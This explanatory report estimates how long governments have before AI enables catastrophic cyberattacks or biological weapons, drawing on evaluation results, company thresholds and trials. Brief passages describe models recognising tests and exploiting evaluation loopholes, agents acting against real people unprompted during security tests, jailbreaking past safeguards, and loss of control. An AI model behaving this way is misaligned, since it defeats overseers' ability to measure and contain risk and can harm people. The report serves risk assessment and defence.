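# How long before AI could enable catastrophic destruction, and what governments can prepare in that time

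## What the window is and how it is calculated

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "the window" is the time between when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a destructive capability and when people who would misuse that capability have it. AI models can already write software, advise on laboratory work and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same skills could help someone shut down a power grid or make a biological weapon. Many arguments about AI policy are based on the belief that there is still time to prepare for this. Whether there is enough time depends on how long the window lasts and how long the preparations take.

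Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems companies develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such controls also hinder good uses, not only bad ones. If they are right, dangerous models will eventually be in use, and societies will need defences by then.

### What counts as catastrophic

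From here on, a catastrophic capability means an AI system's ability to cause, or help someone cause, thousands to millions of deaths or comparable damage. There is no agreed threshold, and the ones in use vary widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, sets a low threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

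OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws like California's, uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. In its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal policy, "severe harm" starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a higher threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and the company ties one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons to consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

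*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, defines catastrophe without using numbers. It describes a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of response from a state and that the state cannot at first manage. It describes an existential event as one that would overwhelm every state and end in the collapse of civilisation or in extinction. The preparations governments know how to make (stockpiles, repairs, emergency plans) mostly concern catastrophes as CNAS defines them.

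Every date in the calculation depends on how much harm counts as catastrophic. A model could plausibly contribute to an incident that kills 50 people some time before it could contribute to one that kills 50,000, so two people who agree about what the model can do can still disagree about whether the danger has arrived.

California's legislators named three sources of catastrophic risk in the findings that open SB 53: hacking with AI, biological attacks, and loss of control. The following sections cover the same three. Attacks on computer systems could cut off power, water or hospital care. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates them as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by themselves, but notes that they could give an attacker access to something worse, such as a nuclear arsenal. 80,000 Hours worries most about biological weapons,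 because pathogens replicate and spread, often undetected. Loss of control does not require a malicious person. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a situation in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

Developers also sort dangerous capabilities by who could use them. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. Another covers models that could stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists on a team trying to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between novices making known threats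 and experts making new ones. Far more people hold a science degree than could fund and staff such a team, so a model that helps novices would presumably reach someone willing to misuse it sooner than one that helps expert teams.

### Models, safeguards and uplift

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Its developer usually runs it on its own servers and adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and watching for suspicious use. Users sometimes get past these safeguards with carefully worded requests, which is called jailbreaking.

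An open-weight model comes without that outer layer. Its developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Bengio and colleagues stress that people who want to misuse the model can remove its safeguards far more easily, and that the developer can never recall it. They also describe large benefits, especially for researchers and companies that could not afford to train their own.

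Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means available, such as a search engine. Researchers measure it by giving people a task and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. The result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools that existed in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these capture risk that builds up slowly over many releases. The alternative is to measure how much risk each release adds to what is already available, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

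A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could create new ones. Developers check for both with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help with, a specified harmful task. These evaluations often do not clearly show that a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability for cyberattacks in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

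### Two different things called "the window"

People use "the window" to mean two different periods, which causes much confusion. The first is the time before any AI model can enable catastrophic destruction. CNAS reasoned this way in June 2024, saying that AI systems did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risks in any field, so government and industry had an opportunity to steer the technology away from the worst threats.

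At other times they mean the time between a capability's appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. This report calls that period the diffusion lag. In this sense, the European think tank CEPS (2026) described the lag between proprietary and open models, which it put at six months, as a potential window for defenders. The diffusion lag exists because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly once one developer has reached it.

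Evidence about when a dangerous capability will exist is little help in estimating how long attackers will then take to get it, and vice versa. Showing that no current model can help a novice make a weapon doesn't establish how fast such a model would spread once it existed. Once a frontier model has the capability, the first period is over, but defenders may still have months before attackers get hold of it. 80,000 Hours warns that the window for putting safeguards in place may be limited, but it could mean either period.

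The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the two stretches together the "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes it as the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, during which defences can be built. But she starts the buffer once there is a clear forecast of the capability, which can be before any model has it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, just as slower spread does. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) and the programme notes to Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* instead start it at the first demonstration of a capability. That makes the buffer equal to the diffusion lag and leaves out any warning before the demonstration. This report uses Toner's starting point for the window.

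### Four dates and two formulas

Four dates are enough to describe the problem for any one capability:

- F, when people can clearly foresee it
- A, when it first appears in a frontier model
- D, when people who would misuse it can get it without safeguards
- U, when someone first uses it to cause serious harm

The window is then

window = D − F

which, if people foresee the capability before it exists, is the warning time (A − F) plus the diffusion lag (D − A). The attacker lag, U − D, comes on top. What a government wants to know is whether defences will be ready before the first serious attack, and for that it has to subtract the time its own work takes:

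slack = (U − F) − (time to decide + time to build)

Slack is positive when defences are in place with time to spare, and negative when they arrive too late to stop the first attack, though they may still stop later ones.

F is the hardest date to pin down. When OpenAI reported on its Deep Research tool, it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Describing a danger without knowing when it will arrive is not enough to set F, so OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, does not count, because nobody knew then when a model would reach its top levels. F can also differ from one party to another. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that a developer who spots dangerous biological capabilities may keep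 quiet if nothing compels it to tell the government. F has then passed for the developer but not for the government. The slack formula uses the government's F, at least for any defence that only a government can order.

D also varies because attackers might jailbreak a guarded model, steal one, or wait for an open-weight model that is good enough. A capable intelligence service may steal a model long before a lone individual can download a comparable one, so a careful calculation would use a separate D for each type of attacker.

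F may come after A. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models later. If F comes after A, the warning time is negative, and the window is shorter than the diffusion lag. For example, if a capability goes unnoticed for four months and takes six months to spread, the window is two months. Toner raises a worse case, in which someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide circulation much better at hacking. A and D then fall on the same day, and there is no window unless someone foresaw the discovery.

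The formulas fit misuse better than loss of control. A system that escapes its developer's control can cause harm before the capability spreads and without an attacker using it. The danger can begin at A, inside the company that built the model, so governments can prepare only in the time between any earlier warning and A. Toner excludes this risk from the argument for adaptation buffers and is much less confident that adapting over time would work against it.

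### A worked example

This example uses invented, round numbers. Suppose people clearly foresee a capability 6 months before it appears in a frontier model. It becomes available without safeguards 6 months after it appears, and someone first uses it for serious harm 6 months after that. The government needs 12 months to decide what to do and 12 to build the defences.

With F at month 0, A falls at month 6, D at month 12 and U at month 18. The window is 12 months. The slack is 18 − (12 + 12), or minus 6 months, because the attack comes at month 18 and the defences come at month 24.

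Gaining 6 months anywhere brings the slack to zero, and gaining more makes it positive. The table shows several ways to gain 9 months and one way to lose 9. All figures are in months.

| Case | Window (D − F) | Time until first serious use (U − F) | Time to decide and build | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 12 | 18 | 24 | −6 |
| Foreseen 15 months before it appears, instead of 6 | 21 | 27 | 24 | +3 |
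| Diffusion lag of 15 months, instead of 6 | 21 | 27 | 24 | +3 |
| Attacker lag of 15 months, instead of 6 | 12 | 27 | 24 | +3 |
| Decision in 3 months, instead of 12 | 12 | 18 | 15 | +3 |
| Foreseen 9 months ahead, diffusion lag of 8, decision in 8 | 17 | 23 | 20 | +3 |
| Noticed 3 months after it appears | 3 | 9 | 24 | −15 |

A month gained at any stage adds the same amount to the window, but some months are much easier to gain than others. The mixed case, with modest gains in three places, looks more achievable than any single gain of 9 months. Governments can also save time by starting to build before their decision is final. The formula doesn't include this saving because it adds the time to decide to the time to build. In this example, a government that begins building halfway through its deliberations saves 6 months.

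The attacker lag is hard to rely on, because defenders do not control it and learn its length only when it ends. A cautious planner might set it to zero, which lowers the slack in the starting case from minus 6 months to minus 12. Defenders also have to use the time to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricting access to frontier models with a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but has real drawbacks, and achieves little if nobody uses that time to make and distribute vaccines.

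The time needed to prepare depends on the threat. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and gave selected companies private access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think those companies may have needed only a few weeks' lead. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks take far longer to put in place, so a window long enough to prepare for a cyberattack can be far too short to prepare for a pathogen.

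## How close AI is to destructive cyberattacks

AI models can now take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help. None of the main public tests shows that a model could use that kind of access to kill thousands of people, and few cover anything beyond the company network. Date A for cyberattacks may therefore have passed under the lower thresholds for catastrophe but not under the higher ones. It also depends on how much of the attack the model has to carry out by itself.

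Much of the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release.

### How researchers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve something hidden there. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need, from novice tasks to expert tasks, which usually require more than ten years' practice. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, average success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level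 tasks.

AISI also uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

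By that point the tasks were too easy to measure the best models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). AISI keeps the cap low so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, also found signs that capture-the-flag tests were nearing their limit.

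Short tasks also don't test whether a model can link dozens of steps across many machines, as a real attack requires. A cyber range tests this by giving the model a goal in a simulated network and leaving it to carry out the whole attack.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI planted a route for it to find. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on each range.

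Zero Energy is a later and much harder range. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and did not deliberately leave a way in. The table shows how often models completed each range.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
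| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Small differences in the table mean little, because ten attempts are few. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and later reported 3 of 10. Models that failed might also have got further with more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven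 models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that performance kept rising with the computing power they could use, with no plateau.

The Zero Energy results are much less likely to be due to luck. AISI announced them on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped it.

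Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. AISI told the models only to take administrative control of the research domain. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

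Some headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing those five hours with the five months spent building Zero Energy is like comparing the time it takes to pass a test with the time it takes to write one. It would be more useful to compare the run with how long a skilled human team would need to break into the same network.

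AISI ran these tests without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. That is the right set-up for dating A, but the results overstate what an ordinary user can get from the same model. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still gets through.

### What the ranges leave out

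The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A model that does well on them might still be easily detected and stopped on a monitored network. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

Zero Energy removed some of these doubts. It has automated protection on individual machines, restricted administrator access and a design that follows many standard defensive practices. But it still has no security team, human or AI, to notice intruders and respond, and it is smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

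A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker already inside the network. The result is therefore strong evidence about moving through a secured network, but weaker evidence about getting into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

The security testing company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded every time on tasks that simulate network attacks, but only 52% of the time on tasks that require avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on the tasks that require avoiding detection. Although the two models were about equally good at hiding, one solved Zero Energy whenever a run finished and the other never solved it, so Zero Energy mostly measures something other than stealth.

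Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This finding and AISI's can both be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a very careful organisation would have.

Other researchers have found similar abilities on different networks. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges, frontier systems completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including some that required getting past defences on the target machine. There were also unplanned incidents in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In one of AISI's own tests, agents took sustained action against real people without being asked to. AISI paused its riskiest cyber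 tests and tightened its controls on internet access, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These incidents show that models can get into badly protected real systems, but not that they could get into those of a power company with a competent security team.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Controlling a company's computers is an early stage of a destructive attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on over 12,000 real cases of AI involvement in cyber incidents. It groups attacks into seven typical chains and looks for bottlenecks, the stages where AI would make the most difference. Looking at each stage also helps in judging how close AI is to destructive attacks, because a model that excels at every stage but one doesn't cause a disaster by itself.

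The table divides an attack that causes mass physical harm into six stages.

| Stage | Evidence that AI can do it alone |
| --- | --- |
| Get in from outside | Some. Models have entered poorly protected real systems, but the range runs began with some access |
| Take control of the company network | Strong, in simulation, including a secured network |
| Stay hidden and keep access | Weak. GPT-6 Astra passed about half of Irregular's evasion tasks, and AISI's ranges had no security team |
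| Reach and attack the systems that run machinery | Some. Mythos Preview did it in 3 of 10 attempts, in one undefended simulation |
| Cause lasting physical damage | None in these tests |
| Do so at many sites at once, faster than people can repair them | None in these tests |

There is little evidence of how well AI can attack industrial control systems. The early version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a 7-step simulation, but it got stuck in the section with office computers, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The later version was the first to complete the simulation, succeeding three times. Success on one simulation may not carry over to real plants, which differ in equipment and layout. Many plants also have safety devices and staff who can run things by hand, so an attacker who controls the computers may still fail to break the machinery.

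The last stage is probably the hardest. Killing thousands of people would most likely require a long power outage over a wide area, or simultaneous failures in services that people rely on to stay alive, rather than a one-day power cut in a single town. An AI model could help by working on many targets in parallel, which human teams struggle to do, but none of AISI's ranges tests for this. In its November 2026 statement *Cyber chief*, the NCSC said it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, though such an attack could fall far short of a catastrophe.

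Economic harm takes fewer stages, because an attacker can stop a business from working without interfering with any machinery. A long shutdown of one very large company, or of a supplier that thousands of companies depend on, could plausibly cost over a billion dollars. The skills AISI has already measured cover most of such an attack. The remaining uncertainties are whether defenders would stop it in time and how quickly the victims would recover.

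### Was Mythos overhyped?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Some security experts were unconvinced. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the affair a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its release had not led to disaster.

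Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*). It treated finding a flaw and building a working exploit for it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

The evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

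The evidence is more evenly balanced on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers. But Anthropic had offered the companies with private access up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on that budget. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

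Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in building exploits, and that it was better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at picking out which flaws matter. That seems right. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct such models and check their work (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). That objection is now weaker, because by November the Astra models were solving Zero Energy with no human help.

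If the sceptics are right that older and smaller models could already find most of these flaws, Mythos was a smaller advance, but attackers also had the capability sooner and from more sources. For finding flaws, both A and D would then be earlier than Anthropic implied.

### Has date A passed?

On 17 November, OpenAI went beyond its August warning and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical under its own standard. One criterion for that rating is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI said its results support the rating for both Astra models. The head start on Zero Energy slightly weakens the evidence for the "from start to finish" part.

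By the standard in California's SB 53, date A has probably also passed. A model that can take over a secured company network can presumably take over many worse-protected ones, and some of those belong to companies whose failure would cost more than $1 billion. This is an inference, since no cyber range measures damage in dollars. The NCSC has reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

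The evidence does not show that a model working alone, or a novice using one, can yet carry out a cyberattack that kills thousands of people or more. Too many of the later stages of such an attack are untested, and the only direct evidence on stealth shows a leading model failing about half the time.

An intelligence service may already have a skilled team that understands power stations and knows how to stay hidden. Such a team might need a model only to speed up the break-in. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so date A could already have passed for states without any public test showing it.

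These judgements could go out of date quickly. AI first completed The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and seven months later it completed Zero Energy in 12 of 12. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

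## How close AI is to enabling biological weapons

Leading AI models score more than twice as high as expert virologists on a written test of laboratory virology. Yet in the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with AI models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than beginners with only the internet. Much of the disagreement about date A for biological weapons is over which result to trust, and whether the trial's result still holds now that the models it used are more than a year old.

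Biology has no equivalent of the cyber ranges where AISI can watch a model carry out a whole attack without hurting anyone. So researchers test pieces of a biological attack, often with harmless substitutes, and then have to judge how the pieces would fit together.

### What an attacker would have to do

A biological attacker has to get through four stages, which the table describes only in general terms.

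| Stage | What it depends on most | What an AI model could supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Knowledge | Much of it |
| Acquisition | Materials, which laws and some suppliers' checks restrict | Advice, but not the materials |
| Production | Hands-on skill and equipment, as well as knowledge | Instructions and help with mistakes |
| Release | Knowledge, equipment and some skill | Advice |

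*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use botulinum toxin as a weapon because its members did not understand the bacterium that makes it. The paper also cites the Global Terrorism Database, which lists only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. At least half of the 36 killed nobody. This record is reassuring only as long as the barriers to such attacks remain, and lack of knowledge is the barrier that AI is best suited to reduce.

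### Planning

Mouton and colleagues ran an early experiment for RAND on planning a biological attack, using two chatbots from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, with each team assigned one of four scenarios. Each researcher could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on the team's plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans' feasibility on a 9-point scale.

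Plans written with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Results from three extra teams suggested that who was on a team mattered more than the chatbot. Two of these teams had little experience of biology or AI, and they came last and third from last even though they had a chatbot. The third, which was skilled at jailbreaking, came first with a score of 5.24, but its scoring process was less demanding, and its chat logs showed that it succeeded mostly by carefully reading published research.

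RAND's experiment was small, with only four teams in the internet-only group. One of the chatbots also refused many questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to RAND's conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, pointing out that the teams only wrote plans. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, noting that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Their result is now mostly of historical interest, as evidence that the chatbots of 2023 added little.

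### Practical knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, comes closer to testing the knowledge that people use in a laboratory. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and working out why an experiment went wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1%.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026, scored 58%. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 59%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on an older version of the test, so these small gaps probably mean nothing. Scores have also stopped rising from one model to the next, which limits what the test can show about new models.

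Comparing scores from different developers is also risky. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another recent model, covers only the 107 questions that need no images, on which experts averaged 21.1%.

Anthropic also uses two longer tasks in which a model has to plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. It considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On paper, then, models already have much of the knowledge an attacker would need, but these tests don't measure how much of it a person could use.

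### Hands-on work

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices perform biology tasks. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

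For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Very few in either group did.

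| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

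The first row compares four successes among 77 people with five among 76. The interval is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With far fewer successes than that, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

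The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had the larger share of people reaching each step except one. They put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Their estimate for a typical task is also an improvement, of about 1.4 times, but they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

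Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so, unlike in the RAND exercise, filters can't explain the result.

### Why high test scores did not become laboratory success

The test questions come from experts and use technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic saw the same problem when specialists and non-specialists tried Mythos 5.1, a much newer model. People who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

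Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

The models also made mistakes. In the task that involved analysing DNA sequences, they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. This explanation is the most likely to be out of date. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors of this kind. General models seem to have improved as well. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, describes an Anthropic trial in which written laboratory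 protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with that model, compared with 6.6 and 5.6 with two earlier models. None of the protocols was complete, and nobody tried them in a laboratory.

People who think the danger is some way off infer from the trial that test scores exaggerate what a beginner can do. They can also point to the 1.4 estimate, whose interval makes an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times per task unlikely. The trial gave participants a laboratory and a stock of materials, an important advantage over a real attacker, who would have to find both.

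People who are more worried reply that the trial had too few successes to rule out substantial help from AI, and that the models it tested are now old. A determined attacker could also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks of half-days. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models.

Both sides are partly right. The trial is good evidence that a high score on a virology test does not show that a beginner can do the work, but it is poor evidence about what a beginner could do with a model from December 2026.

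### Models that design biology

Biological design models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences and propose new ones, matter here as well as chatbots. Radical Numerics (2026), which makes one called Omnii-1, announced in October that doctors had given a patient phages (viruses that infect bacteria) that the model had designed. The company says these were the first AI-generated phages to reach a human patient. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports on similar work against resistant bacteria.

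Designing a phage that kills bacteria doesn't show that a model could design a virus that infects people, because the two are very different. Skilled people also still have to make and test the designs. For now, these models probably help trained teams develop something new much more than they help beginners copy something known.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, is for models that could help novices with known weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace a world-leading specialist on a team developing a new weapon.

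The lower threshold first led to stricter safeguards in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company added them because it could not rule out that the model gave novices this kind of help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* reporter Perrigo (2025) that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices in internal tests.

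Sixteen months later, Anthropic was still acting from caution when it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities (*System Card*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it had written in the card for Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. These decisions show when the company thought the risk was too high to ignore, which may be well before or after a model would make the difference for a novice.

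OpenAI's High and Critical levels correspond roughly to CB-1 and CB-2. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies took this step within about two months of each other. But because OpenAI compares models against a 2021 baseline, a model can count as High even if it adds little to what other chatbots already offer.

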